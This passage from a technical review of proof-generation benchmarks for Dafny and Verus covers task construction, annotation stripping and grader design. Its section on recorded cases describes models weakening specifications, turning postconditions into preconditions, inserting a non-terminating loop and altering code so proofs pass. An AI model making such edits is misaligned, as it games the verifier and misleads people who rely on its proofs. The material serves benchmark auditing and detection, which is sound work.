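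An added `expect` therefore changes the compiled program and introduces an assumption, so the resulting theorem covers only runs that pass the check. Even a check that always passes can slow the program. Inside the loop of `BinarySearch`, this check would examine every element to the left of the window on each pass, which would cancel the speed advantage of binary search.

In Verus, a proof assertion and a run-time assertion differ by one character. The solver checks `assert(...)` before the program runs, whereas `assert!(...)` is Rust's ordinary run-time check. Adding an `assert!(...)` therefore changes the implementation.

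### The DARe classification

Researchers had to draw this boundary before language models wrote proofs. *DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (Grov, Cameron and McGregor, 2017) describes DARe, a tool that deletes unnecessary annotations from Dafny programs. It removes one annotation at a time from each method, reruns the verifier, and restores the annotation if the proof fails.

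DARe classifies assertions, lemma calls, invariants, termination measures and calculations as removable. A calculation is a chain of small steps from one formula to another, written with the keyword `calc`. DARe keeps all contracts and lemma declarations. It also keeps variable declarations, assignments, loops and conditionals, even when they are ghost code. This protects assignments such as `m := best;`, but it also preserves ghost variables that served only the proof.

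Grov and colleagues acknowledge that others might draw the line elsewhere. One difficulty they raise is that a recursive method can replace a loop, and its preconditions and postconditions then serve as loop invariants. These conditions are really proof guidance, but they have the same syntax as the contract that a user cares about.

The team ran DARe on 252 programs from Dafny's own library and test suite. It removed 88% of the annotations, leaving 345 out of 2,869. The breakdown by type gives a less dramatic picture:

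| Type of annotation | Total | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 657 | 599 | 91% |
| Lemma calls | 491 | 416 | 85% |
| Invariants | 393 | 102 | 26% |
| Termination measures | 168 | 40 | 24% |
| Whole calculations | 114 | 101 | 89% |
| Sum of the rows | 1,823 | 1,258 | 69% |

The headline figure of 88% may be unreliable, because the rows add up to 565 remaining annotations, more than the supposed total of 345. The contrast between types is more informative. Most assertions and lemma calls were unnecessary, but about three-quarters of the invariants were needed.

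Grov and colleagues suggest that programmers had left some assertions in the code after debugging, and that improvements to Dafny had made others redundant. In a binary search much like `BinarySearch`, DARe deleted the termination measure and two of the three bounds on the search window. The numbers come from the 2017 version of Dafny and a collection written mostly by Dafny's main developer, whom the team expected to write leaner proofs than other people.

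The reference proof for a proof-only task may be much longer than necessary. A model may satisfy the verifier with a few invariants where the original had a page of assertions.

### Effects by construct

The table assumes that the verifier accepts the program and that the model makes no other changes.

| Edit | Compiled program | Theorem | New assumption | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion, loop invariant or proof block | same | same | none | yes |
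| New ghost variable | same | same | none | yes |
| New lemma with a complete proof, with or without preconditions | same | same | none | yes |
| `decreases` with a measure | same | same | none | yes |
| `modifies` on a loop | same | same | none | yes |
| Precondition on the given method | same | weaker: covers fewer inputs | none | no |
| Postcondition on a called method that has a body | same | stronger | none | original theorem still follows, but S′ differs from S |
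| Postcondition on a called method without a body | same | rests on the new postcondition | the new postcondition | no |
| Changed body of a predicate in the specification | changes if executable code calls it | different | none | no |
| Broader `modifies` on a method | same | weaker: more memory may change | none | no |
| Broader `reads` on an existing function | same | same result, but less known about when the function's value can change | none | no |
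| `decreases *` | same | weaker: termination not covered | none | no |
| Changed assignment to a ghost output | same | same wording, but a loose contract may hold for an easier reason | none | no |
| `expect` | extra check | weaker: covers only runs that pass the check | the checked condition | no |

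## How proof-only tasks are made from verified programs

Most proof-only tasks start as already-verified programs. Benchmark builders decide which constructs count as proof annotations and delete them. Teams make different choices, so two benchmarks that share the same programs can pose different problems.

### Collecting the programs

Most of DafnyBench comes from GitHub. Loughridge and colleagues downloaded the public Dafny files from before the end of 2023, about 15,000 in all. Removing near-duplicates left about 5,000. They then discarded the files that did not verify and set aside those from Clover, an existing benchmark of textbook programs, which left 1,112 files.

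Two more filters halved the collection. The team dropped 374 files that had no `ensures` clause, and so specified nothing about a method's results, and 459 that had no assertions or invariants to delete. These counts include 277 files that failed both filters, and 556 files remained. The team then brought the total to 782 by adding 62 programs from Clover and 164 from dafny-synthesis, whose creators had used GPT-4 to translate short Python exercises into Dafny. The average program has about 1,900 characters, and the average deleted proof has about 260.

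Verus was too new for this approach. When the *AutoVerus* team built its benchmark, Verus-Bench, fewer than ten projects on GitHub used the language. The team tried to cut small tasks out of those projects but failed, because each function depended on too much other code. It therefore took most of its 150 tasks from three existing benchmarks:

| Source | Programs available | Left out | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
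| MBPP-DFY, the Python exercises in Dafny | 153 | 67 that needed no annotations, 8 that were too hard to translate | 78 |
| CloverBench, with Verus versions by its own authors | 39 | 21 that needed no annotations, 4 with weaker specifications than their variants, 3 that the latest Verus could not verify | 11 |
| Diffy, array programs in C | 69 | 31 that required non-linear arithmetic | 38 |

The other 23 tasks come from Verus tutorials and libraries. To limit bias, people who did not work on the AutoVerus tool prepared the MBPP and CloverBench tasks.

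### Which annotations the builders delete

Loughridge and colleagues delete only `assert` and `invariant` statements. In `BinarySearch`, this removes the whole proof, but in programs with longer proofs, a good deal of guidance remains. `decreases` clauses stay, and so do lemma calls such as `MidInWindow(low, high);`, which show the model which fact the proof needs and where. This matters because the average DafnyBench program contains 1.4 lemmas. However, the team leaves no marker where a line was deleted. A `TODO` comment there would make the task easier, and programmers who need help with a proof don't have such comments.

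Ma and colleagues use the same 782 programs but also delete termination measures and lemma calls. When a proof depends on lemmas, their model has to work out which ones to apply and where. Scores on their version are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the original, even though both are called DafnyBench.

A third version goes in the opposite direction. Silva, Martins and Mendes (2025), in *DAISY*, keep the invariants and delete only assertions, to test a tool that suggests missing ones. They made three sets of tasks from DafnyBench:

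- 236 tasks with one assertion missing
- 184 tasks with two missing
- 28 tasks with every assertion missing, and at least three in total

In each case they ran Dafny after the deletion and kept the task only if verification failed. For the pairs, they also required that each assertion be necessary on its own. Suppose a program still verifies without assertion A as long as it has assertion B. If both are missing, a model only has to find B, so the task is no harder than one with a single gap. The 448 tasks come from a smaller number of programs, since a method with several necessary assertions yields several tasks.

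Ma and colleagues also apply their procedure to SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in widely used Python projects. Each task has a Python program, written for the Nagini verifier, that captures the behaviour required to resolve the issue. The specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench, and often cover several functions that call one another.

### Tasks cut from large projects

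Two teams later managed to make tasks from large Verus projects, in different ways.

*RAG-Verus* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the project intact and deletes the proof of one function at a time. Its benchmark, RepoVBench, uses VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines on AMD processors. The team extracted 2,073 pieces of code, 1,656 of which were functions they could index. Of these, 460 contained proof lines. The team dropped 77 that Verus could verify without those lines, which left 383 tasks. In 331 of them, the original proof depends on other functions in the project.

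The team reports that the deleted proofs total 8,108 lines, with a mean of 17 lines per task and a median of 8. The total and the mean do not match, because 8,108 lines over 383 tasks would average about 21. The average over the original 460 functions would be about 17.6, so the team may have calculated one of the figures before the last filter.

The other functions in VeriSMo keep their proofs, and the team's tool finds similar ones to show the model as examples. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) wanted to rule out this kind of help in *VeruSAGE-Bench*. They made 849 tasks from eight projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. They first removed, by hand, functions that needed no proof annotations. For each remaining function, they ran Verus in a mode that records every definition the function uses, and used the record to build a single file that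 verifies by itself. They then deleted all the proof annotations from the file.

The file still contains the functions that the target function relies on, but without their proofs. Yang and colleagues mark these functions so that Verus accepts their contracts without checking them. This introduces unproved assumptions, but the acceptance rule allows them because they are part of the base program. The assumptions are harmless because the original project contains the missing proofs.

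In 460 of the 849 tasks, the human proof uses helper lemmas. The normal version of these tasks keeps the lemma statements and deletes their proofs. The model can use the lemmas without proving them, so it can see how the human author divided up the argument. Yang and colleagues also made a harder version of each task that deletes the lemma statements too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell from 71% on the normal version to 57% on the harder one. The harder version carries a small risk of impossible tasks, because some lemmas are really axioms that can't be proved from the rest of the file. The team tried to keep those but acknowledges that it may have missed some.

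Tasks from large projects also require a different kind of proof. Yang and colleagues compared the two Verus benchmarks, averaging over tasks:

| Per task | Verus-Bench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Lines of loop invariants | 7 | 1 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Loop invariants make up most of the proof text in Verus-Bench but under 2% in VeruSAGE-Bench. One reason is that many VeruSAGE-Bench tasks involve proving a lemma, which has no executable code of its own and therefore no algorithm to replace.

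Researchers have continued to build suites of this kind. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes 755 tasks from four Verus projects. *KVerus* (2026) covers 359 tasks in three suites. Those from the memory manager CortenMM average 193 lines of specification and 195 lines of proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives results for only 560 of the 849 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, because the other 289 come from projects that supplied training data.

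### A single empty proof body

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) starts from specifications in TLA+ rather than from verified programs. TLA+ is a language that engineers use to model databases and other distributed systems. A TLA+ specification describes the states a system can begin in and the steps it can take. Its properties are statements about every possible sequence of steps, for example that two servers never hold the same lock, or that every request eventually gets an answer.

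The team translated these specifications and properties into Verus. Each task is a file with three regions. The first has 755 lines of definitions and proof rules for reasoning about sequences of steps, and is identical in every task. The second describes the system as a mathematical model, without an implementation, and states the theorem. The third is a proof function with an empty body. The AI model returns only the text of that body, and the team's software inserts it into the file before running Verus. The AI model therefore cannot edit the system or the theorem, but it also has to fit its whole proof into that function body.

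The team translated 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property in two ways. A conventional translation program produced 5,160 usable tasks, and an agent based on a language model produced 12,352. A task is usable if Verus reports exactly one error, the missing proof. An AI system then searched for proofs and found 3,094 for the first group and 492 for a sample of 500 from the second. For the evaluation, the team chose 40 properties that had proofs in both translations.

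The task sets compare as follows. The last column concerns tasks that the verifier can prove with nothing added.

| Task set | Tasks | What the model receives besides code and specification | What the builders delete | Tasks that need no additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original | 782 | lemma calls, termination measures | assertions, invariants | 208 included |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 782 | lemma declarations | assertions, invariants, termination measures, lemma calls | not filtered out |
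| DAISY | 448 | invariants and any remaining assertions | one, two or all assertions | left out |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 257 | nothing further | all proof annotations | 243 left out |
| Verus-Bench | 150 | nothing further | all proof annotations | 88 left out |
| RepoVBench | 383 | the rest of the project, with its proofs | proof lines of one function | 77 left out |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, normal | 849 | statements of helper lemmas | all proof annotations, including lemma proofs | left out by hand |
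| VeruSAGE-Bench, no-lemma | 460 | nothing further, except axioms | the lemma statements too | left out by hand |
| TLA-Verus | 40 | proof rules; a system model takes the place of code | nothing: the proof body starts empty | left out |

### Deletions that go wrong

Deleting annotations sounds simple, but a procedure that does not understand the language's grammar can damage the program. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 base programs in DafnyBench, or 9%, did not compile. The original programs were fine, so the damage came from the stripping. One of them is a method that adds one to every odd number in an array. Its loop had a three-line invariant about the elements already processed: the odd ones have grown by one and the others are unchanged. The stripping removed only the first of the three lines. In this shortened listing, `old(s[j])` means the value of `s[j]` when the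 method started:

```
while i < s.Length
                                    // first line of the invariant: deleted
    if old(s[j]) % 2 == 1 then ...  // second line: left behind
    else ...                        // third line: left behind
```

The leftover lines are not valid Dafny at that point in a program, so a model can succeed only by deleting them or turning them back into an invariant. A grader that required all the given text to stay in place as code would make the task impossible. The leftovers also reveal most of an invariant that the model is supposed to find. Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 programs with Dafny's own parser, which recognises an invariant as a unit however many lines it occupies. The repair raised their two models' verification rate by a little under 4%.

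Some assertions are goals rather than hints, and a parser cannot tell which are which. In an example from Silva and colleagues, a `Main` method searches a sorted sequence for the number 10, then asserts that the matching positions start at 4 and end just before 7. This assertion tests the search method, and three assertions nested inside it help Dafny prove it. If a benchmark builder deletes all four, Dafny no longer has to prove that the positions are correct.

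Silva and colleagues say that many assertions in DafnyBench are tests of this sort, and give this as one reason so few programs fail when every assertion is missing. The original DafnyBench procedure also deletes every assertion, so it must have removed some proof goals along with the hints. Verus-Bench has the same ambiguity. Some of its tutorial programs state their postconditions as assertions, so deleting all assertions would delete part of the specification.

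### Programs that need no annotations

Deleting a proof does not always create a task. Loughridge and colleagues ran Dafny on their base programs and found that many still verified:

| Source | Programs | Verify with nothing added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 556 | 113 | 20% |
| Clover | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| dafny-synthesis | 164 | 72 | 44% |
| Total | 782 | 208 | 27% |

The counts add up to 26.6% of the benchmark, slightly less than the 26.9% success rate that the same paper reports with no language model.

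Some programs in Clover and dafny-synthesis need no help, probably because they have no loops. Banerjee and colleagues count 24 programs without loops among 63 in their copy of Clover and 85 among 164 in the translated Python exercises, close to the 23 and 72 that need no help. For the GitHub programs, the filters had already removed files without assertions or invariants, so each of the 113 had at least one annotation that its author had written but Dafny did not need. Grov and colleagues likewise found that most assertions in their Dafny programs were unnecessary.

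A model that returned every base program unchanged would therefore solve more than a quarter of DafnyBench. The easy programs also shrink the differences between models' scores. If a model solves 60% of the benchmark, or 469 programs, including all 208 easy ones, it has solved 261 of the 574 that require any work, which is about 45%.

Most later builders left such programs out, as the *AutoVerus* team did with 88 candidates for Verus-Bench. Ma and colleagues use only the 257 SWE-Proof tasks whose reference proofs contain annotations, since Nagini proves the other 243 unaided. This filter is weaker than the one in *DAISY* because a reference proof may contain annotations that the verifier does not need, as the 113 GitHub programs show. Some of the 257 tasks may therefore still be trivial. When training models, Ma and colleagues partly address this by giving no credit for re-establishing a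 reference annotation that already holds in the stripped program.

Whether a program needs help can also change with the verifier version. Loughridge and colleagues selected their programs with Dafny 4.3.0, while Banerjee and colleagues tested models with version 4.11.0. A newer verifier may prove some programs unaided and fail on others that used to verify. *AutoVerus* had to drop three CloverBench programs for the second reason.

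### Why the model never meets wrong code

Almost all of these tasks come from programs with finished proofs. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of 500 tasks in the Lean proof language, explicitly requires every task to have a valid proof. This way, if a model fails, the builders know that the task was possible, at least with the verifier version they used.

But making tasks from verified programs also means that the code always meets its specification. Suppose that `BinarySearch` contained a common mistake, with `low := mid` in place of `low := mid + 1`. Searching for 2 in an array that holds only the number 1 would then go on forever, because `low` would stay at 0, and no annotation could prove that the loop ends. A programmer who asked for a proof of this method would want to hear about the bug. In a proof-only benchmark, however, reporting a bug is always wrong, so a model should always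 keep trying new annotations. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can tell a missing annotation from a faulty program.

Programs are filtered before any annotations are deleted. Between the second and third steps of building DafnyBench, the collection shrank from about 5,000 files to 1,112, presumably mostly because files failed to verify. Loughridge and colleagues do not break down the reasons. Some files may have had bugs or wrong specifications, some may have been written for another version of Dafny, and others may have been correct programs with unfinished proofs. These last programs would have made excellent test cases, but they are hard to identify without doing the proofs.

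Yang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a file with 10 unproved lemmas from Atmosphere, the operating system among their eight projects, which was still under development. The model flagged five of the lemmas as incorrectly stated, and the human experts agreed about all five. One lemma stated that if the first element of a sequence is removed, its value does not appear in the rest, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. The model added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates and then proved the corrected lemma. In a proof-only task, a grader would have to reject this answer because it changes the specification.

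Errors were less common elsewhere in Atmosphere. Yang and colleagues found another 25 functions with incomplete proofs, and the same model completed 23 of them. The share of unfinished proofs that are impossible evidently varies widely, even within one project. *TLA-Verus* covers a much larger collection, and its translation agent classified 2,851 of the 16,459 properties (17%) as unprovable, often because the original specification relied on assumptions that its author had not written down. A language model made these classifications, and some may be wrong.

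A model that helps build a benchmark can also limit how hard it is. Loughridge and colleagues raise this concern about dafny-synthesis, since GPT-4 may have produced only programs it could verify. The same concern applies to *TLA-Verus*. Strelbytska and colleagues know that its 40 tasks are provable because a system running Anthropic's Opus model had already proved them. Their search found no proof for 2,066 of the 5,160 usable tasks from the conventional translator. Some of those theorems may be false and others merely difficult, but the evaluation set includes none of them.

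## Recorded cases of models changing the given program

Several research teams have published examples of models changing code or specifications they were supposed to leave alone. Some of these changes look like careless copying, while others are hard to explain except as ways to avoid the proof. The examples show that such changes can happen but give little indication of how often they do.

### A loop that skips the first element

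*AutoVerus* gives an example from Diffy, one of the sources of its tasks. The loop adds up array elements. Here it is in shorter notation, with `total` standing for the array element that holds the running total:

```
while i < N {
    if i == 0 { total = 0; }          // first pass: reset the total
    else { total = total + a[i]; }    // later passes: add an element
    i = i + 1;
}
```

When given this loop, GPT-4 tends to return the following instead:

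```
total = 0;                    // the reset now comes before the loop
while i < N {
    total = total + a[i];     // every pass adds an element
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The new version computes a different number from the original, though it looks like a routine tidy-up because it sets the total to zero once and removes a branch from the loop. If `i` starts at 0 and `a` is [5, 1, 2], the original sets the total to 0 on its first pass without adding the 5, then adds 1 and 2 to get 3. The edited loop adds all three elements and gets 8. The two versions agree on a non-empty array only if its first element is zero.

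The edit also simplifies the invariant. In the original loop, `total` may hold any value before the first pass, so an invariant about it must make an exception for `i == 0`. In the edited loop, `total` always equals the sum of the first `i` elements.

Whether this edit helps a model pass depends on the specification, which the printed example omits. A postcondition that fixed the exact total would rule out the edited loop, but a looser one might allow both versions. For example, if every element were 1 and the postcondition only required the total to be at most `N`, the original's total of `N - 1` and the edited loop's total of `N` would both satisfy it.

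### A partition loop that starts one place earlier

The changed initial value that Banerjee and colleagues report comes from a loop that partitions an array, as quicksort does. Here is the original loop without its invariants, with comments added:

```
b := a + 1;            // the model changed this to b := a
while b < n
{
  if X[b] <= p {
    var t := X[b];     // swap X[a] and X[b]
    X[b] := X[a];
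    X[a] := t;
    a := a + 1;
  }
  b := b + 1;
}
```

The loop moves elements no larger than `p` towards the front of the array `X`. The variable `b` steps through the array, and `a` marks where the next small element should go.

Suppose `X` is [3, 1, 2], `p` is 2, `n` is 3 and `a` starts at 0. Both versions end with [1, 2, 3] and `a` at 2, so the two small elements come before position `a`. The edited loop makes an extra pass at position 0, but this changes nothing because 3 is larger than `p`.

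The results differ if the first element is small. With [1, 3, 2] and the same other values, the loops run as follows:

| Position `b` | Original: array and `a` after the pass | Edited: array and `a` after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no pass | [1, 3, 2], `a` = 1 |
| 1 | [1, 3, 2], `a` = 0 | [1, 3, 2], `a` = 1 |
| 2 | [2, 3, 1], `a` = 1 | [1, 2, 3], `a` = 2 |

Here the edited loop partitions the array, but the original does not, because it leaves the 1 behind the 3. The original program probably never reaches this loop with a small element at position `a`. The printed excerpt omits the starting value of `a`, but an earlier loop may well move `a` past any small elements at the front. In that case, the edit never affects the final array or the final value of `a`.

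The edit does make the proof easier, however. The human author's invariants were:

```
invariant 0 <= a < b <= n + 1
invariant b == n + 1 ==> a == n
```

The human author's loop invariants allow for the case where `a` starts at `n`, perhaps because every element is small. The original program then sets `b` to `n + 1`, beyond the usual range. The model wrote only `a <= b <= n`, which holds in the edited program but is false on entry in the original whenever `a` equals `n`. The edit therefore let the model avoid a case that the human author had to handle.

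### Postconditions turned into preconditions

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes VeruSyn, a system that uses models to generate verified Verus programs as training data. Its creators found that models often made programs verify by cheating, and that smaller models were especially prone to this. The most common method was to change the specification. In one example, a model deleted a single keyword from the header of a lemma:

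```
proof fn nat_set_size(s: Set<nat>, bound: nat)
    requires
        forall |i: nat| (0 <= i < bound <==> s.contains(i)),
    ensures                  // the model deleted this line
        s.finite(),
        s.len() == bound,
```

The lemma should prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below `bound` is finite and has `bound` elements. Without the word `ensures`, Verus parses the last two lines as further preconditions, so the lemma assumes both facts instead of proving them.

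Dropping one word could be a copying error, but the assertions in the lemma's body make that look less likely. They derive each fact from itself, which works only if both facts are already available. An accident is still possible because VeruSyn generated 43.2 million programs. Even unlikely combinations of errors would occur among that many, and those that happened to verify would attract the most attention.

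Another example leaves less doubt. The function `rolling_max` takes a list of numbers and returns, for each position, the largest number so far. Proving it correct requires invariants for its main loop. A model wrote none, and instead inserted this line just before the function returns its result:

```
loop { assert(true); }
```

The loop never ends, so the program never reaches the return statement and Verus has nothing to prove about the result. Because the loop is executable code, the compiled function would hang on every call. Nobody would add this line while copying or tidying the function. Verus has since started requiring a termination measure for every loop.

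### How often models make such changes

Ma and colleagues measured the rate of altered submissions while training five Qwen models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters, on DafnyBench. Their software audits every submission, and before training, 10% to 45% failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell during training at every size and reached nearly zero for the largest model. When that model was trained on code generation for SWE-Proof, the failure rate ended at 0.4%.

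Ma and colleagues describe the initial figure as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told to leave alone. Their logs show that the audit also rejects other changes, including edits to executable code in annotation repair. In one code generation task, it rejected a program for adding an assumption and for omitting a method named `test0`. The 10% to 45% range therefore covers several kinds of change, and the share that involved a weaker specification may be much lower.

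A model that altered 45% of its submissions would not necessarily get false credit on 45% of tasks. Many altered programs fail to verify, so they would not raise a score even without an audit. A model can also submit several times per task, and its best submission counts. Early in annotation-repair training on DafnyBench, the average was 2.4 submissions per task.

Ma and colleagues also gave the DafnyBench annotation-repair tasks to two more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which produced programs that passed both the verifier and the audit on 90.7% and 95.4% of the tasks, respectively. Sonnet therefore ended with an altered program on at most 9.3% of the tasks, and Opus on at most 4.6%. The true figures may be zero, since the remaining tasks include ordinary failed proofs. These limits exclude any changes the models made in earlier submissions and then corrected.

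Other evidence is less precise. *AutoVerus* lists changes to code and specifications among the "cheating behaviors" that its software filters out, and describes many or most of the candidate proofs as too flawed to pursue, but those flaws include ordinary errors. The VeruSyn team's breakdown of its 43.2 million programs shows how many remained after duplicates were removed and how many verified, but not how many were rejected as cheating.

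### Whether the changes inflated earlier scores

Banerjee and colleagues say that cheating led earlier researchers to overestimate how well models performed, and that the checks used for DafnyBench missed some cases. This is plausible because those checks did not cover executable code, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many programs were altered, so the size of the effect is unknown.

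The paper lists separate improvements from repairing broken base programs, removing bad invariants and giving the model hints, but gives no figure for the component that rejects altered code. Readers also cannot work out how many programs were rejected from the number of attempts, because in the algorithm as printed, a rejected program does not use up one of the model's ten attempts. The claim itself is confusingly worded, since it gives overestimation as a reason why earlier studies reported lower verification rates, but overestimation would have made those rates higher.

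Anyone with the saved answers from the earlier experiments could measure the inflation directly by comparing each successful answer with its base program and counting those with changed code or specifications. They would need to treat the 70 broken DafnyBench programs separately, because a model has to change the given text in those.

### Telling accidents from exploitation

A model is likely to change the program by accident when it has to return the whole file. Banerjee and colleagues explain that earlier systems have the model do this because it is difficult to specify where each annotation belongs, especially in programs with nested loops. The average DafnyBench program is several times longer than its deleted proof, so the model has to copy far more text than it needs to write, and it may change any line it copies.

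A log from Ma and colleagues contains two changes that look accidental. The task was to prove a method that collects the even numbers in an array, using a loop that begins `for i := 0 to arr.Length`. In its first submission, before it had received any error messages, the 35-billion-parameter model replaced this with a `while` loop and a separate counter. The new loop does the same thing and is, if anything, slightly harder to prove, because Dafny automatically infers the range of `i` in a `for` loop. The submission failed to verify.

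Two submissions later, the model returned an empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove. The model most likely made a mistake when writing out its answer, though this submission would look like blatant cheating on its own. Just before submitting it, the model had correctly worked out which invariant was missing and written that it would add it. Its next submission restored the program, added that invariant and verified.

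In another log, the model wrote about whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. Such reasoning is good evidence of exploitation, but a log without it is only weak evidence that no exploitation occurred. Ma and colleagues cite research in which penalising such reasoning taught models to hide it.

Researchers can test whether an edit helped the proof by moving the model's annotations back into the original program and running the verifier again. If the proof still works, the model gained nothing from the edit. The partition loop would fail this test if `a` can start at `n`, because the model's invariant does not cover that case. A failure shows that the edit made the proof easier, but the model might still have made the edit by accident.

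To estimate how often a model changes programs by accident, researchers could ask it to copy each program without proving anything. It would have no proof to avoid, so any changes would be copying errors. If the model made many more changes when it also had to write a proof, and most of them simplified the proof, that would suggest exploitation. An increase in such changes after failed attempts would also be suspicious.

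These comparisons would have to include submissions that failed to verify. Suppose a model makes random copying errors, some of which make the proof easier and others harder. Programs with easier proofs are more likely to verify, so a researcher who looked only at verified programs would see mostly changes that made the proof easier and might conclude that the model was cheating deliberately.

Accidental copying errors should matter less for coding agents, which can edit a file in place instead of retyping the given code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* includes a log in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 85 lines of proof to a 496-line file and then revised them until the file verified. If an agent working this way changes the given code, the change is harder to dismiss as a copying error.

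The VeruSyn team warns that without a filter, a model trained on its own verified programs would cheat more and more. This could happen even if every original edit was accidental, because edits that simplify proofs would be overrepresented among the programs that verify. Ma and colleagues' training penalised every altered submission, so it would have discouraged careless copying as well as exploitation. The fall in audit failure rates they observed therefore does not show that the models had been cheating on purpose.

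## How graders detect edits to the code or specification

The verifier receives only the candidate, so a grader that enforces the acceptance rule must supply the base program. Benchmark graders do this in four ways: they search the candidate's text for forbidden changes, parse both programs and compare what remains after removing annotations, compare only the two specifications, or insert only the model's annotations into their own copy of the program.

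### Five answers to the `Find` task

The base program for `Find` is the method without its two invariants. Suppose that five models each return a complete program.

One model adds the original invariants and changes nothing else.

Another adds the same invariants but also changes the initialisation. In place of `i := 0;` it writes:

```
i := if a.Length > 0 && a[0] != x then 1 else 0;
```

The search now starts at position 1 whenever the first element is not `x`. A simpler edit such as `i := 1;` would fail verification, because the invariant `0 <= i <= a.Length` would be false on entry for an empty array. The longer edit satisfies both invariants on entry. It also returns the same results as the original, because the specification of `Find` allows only one result for each input. However, the code is still different from the original, and its proof is slightly different too.

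A third model adds a precondition to the header and a single invariant to the loop:

```
requires a.Length == 0
invariant i == 0
```

The proof goes through, but it covers only empty arrays.

The fourth model adds the original invariants and a new lemma, which it calls just before `i := i + 1;`:

```
lemma Extend(a: array<int>, x: int, i: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] != x
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x
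  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i + 1 ==> a[k] != x
{ }
```

`Find` doesn't need this lemma, but a harder program might need a similar one, and a proof-only task allows it.

The last model adds the original invariants and renames `i` to `index` throughout the method, including the header and postconditions, without changing the meaning.

All five programs meet the specifications they contain, so running the verifier cannot distinguish between them. A good grader would accept the invariants and the new lemma, and reject the changed initialisation and the added precondition. Renaming the variable is harmless, but it violates the instructions given to the model.

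### Instructions and text checks

DafnyBench tells the model to leave the given lines alone and checks the program it returns. The instruction may make edits rarer, but it cannot detect them. Loughridge and colleagues state success conditions that protect only the `requires` and `ensures` statements in the given text.

The README for the published dataset has even less detail. In it, Loughridge and colleagues describe evaluation as asking a model to fill in the missing hints and checking whether Dafny verifies the result, and refer readers to a directory of scripts. The paper does not explain how the scripts decide whether a model has preserved the contracts. Banerjee and colleagues call the scripts "ad hoc checkers" that miss corner cases. They illustrate the risk with the partition loop whose initial value a model changed, but don't identify the cases that the scripts miss.

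The stated condition has two plausible readings, and each gives the wrong verdict on one of the five programs. In one place, Loughridge and colleagues require the model to preserve all preconditions and postconditions. A script could enforce this by checking that every original clause still appears somewhere in the candidate. It would correctly accept the new lemma, but it would also wrongly accept the added precondition, because all the original clauses of `Find` are still present.

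Elsewhere the paper states that the model must not modify the `requires` and `ensures` statements. A stricter script could collect all such statements from both files and require the two lists to match. That would reject the added precondition, but it would also reject the new lemma, whose three clauses are not in the base program. To handle both cases correctly, the script would have to parse the program to determine which declaration each clause belongs to.

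Layout and comments can also cause errors in text searches. The second postcondition of `BinarySearch` runs over two lines. If a script compared only lines that begin with `ensures`, a model could replace the second line with `true` and pass. The same error broke 70 base programs in DafnyBench. A model could also turn a postcondition into a comment, and a simple search would still find its text in the file. An exact text match would reject harmless changes in spacing, such as `0<=i` in place of `0 <= i`.

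Neither script would reject the changed initialisation, because that change leaves every contract alone. But text checks work even on files that a parser cannot read, including those 70 broken programs. A grader that parses its base programs needs them repaired first.

### Stripping both programs and comparing them

The checker in DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser. Banerjee and colleagues use it to separate the annotations from the rest of the candidate, and they accept the candidate only if what remains is identical to the base program. The *AutoVerus* team built a similar tool for Verus, named Lynette. This pseudocode combines the two designs and adds some precautions:

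```
accept(base, candidate):
    B := parse(base)
    C := parse(candidate)                  // reject if parsing fails
    for each declaration d in B:
        c := the declaration in C with the same full name as d
        if there is no such c, or strip(d) != strip(c): reject
    for each declaration c in C that B lacks:
        if c is not a lemma or a ghost definition: reject
        if the name of c already occurs in B: reject
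    if C has an unproved assumption that B lacks: reject
    run the verifier on the candidate and return its verdict

strip(d):
    remove invariants, assertions, lemma calls and termination measures
    remove ghost variables that the base program lacks
    ignore comments and spacing
    keep everything else, including contracts and ghost outputs
```

The candidate that adds only invariants passes because stripping it gives back the base program. The candidate with the changed initialisation still has its new assignment after stripping, and the one with the added precondition still has its extra clause, so both fail. The new lemma passes because it is a separate declaration, and stripping removes the call to it from `Find`.

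The grader has to strip proof annotations from the base program as well as the candidate. The base programs in DafnyBench still contain termination measures and lemma calls. If a grader removed these from the candidate but not from the base program, it would reject a program that the model had returned untouched. Stripping both also lets a model replace a given termination measure with a better one. Banerjee and colleagues recommend this for some recursive methods in one of the proof strategies they supply to their models.

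A Dafny grader needs more than a syntax tree to remove ghost code reliably, because Dafny infers which code is ghost. The call `Extend(a, x, i);` looks like a call to an ordinary method, so the grader has to find the declaration of `Extend` before it can remove the call. Verus labels ghost code explicitly, which makes it easier to remove.

Lynette is built on the parser in Verus itself. According to *AutoVerus*, it makes three comparisons or searches:

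- It erases the ghost code from both files and compares the remaining Rust syntax trees, to establish that the files compile to the same executable.
- It compares preconditions and postconditions.
- It searches the candidate for constructs such as `assume`.

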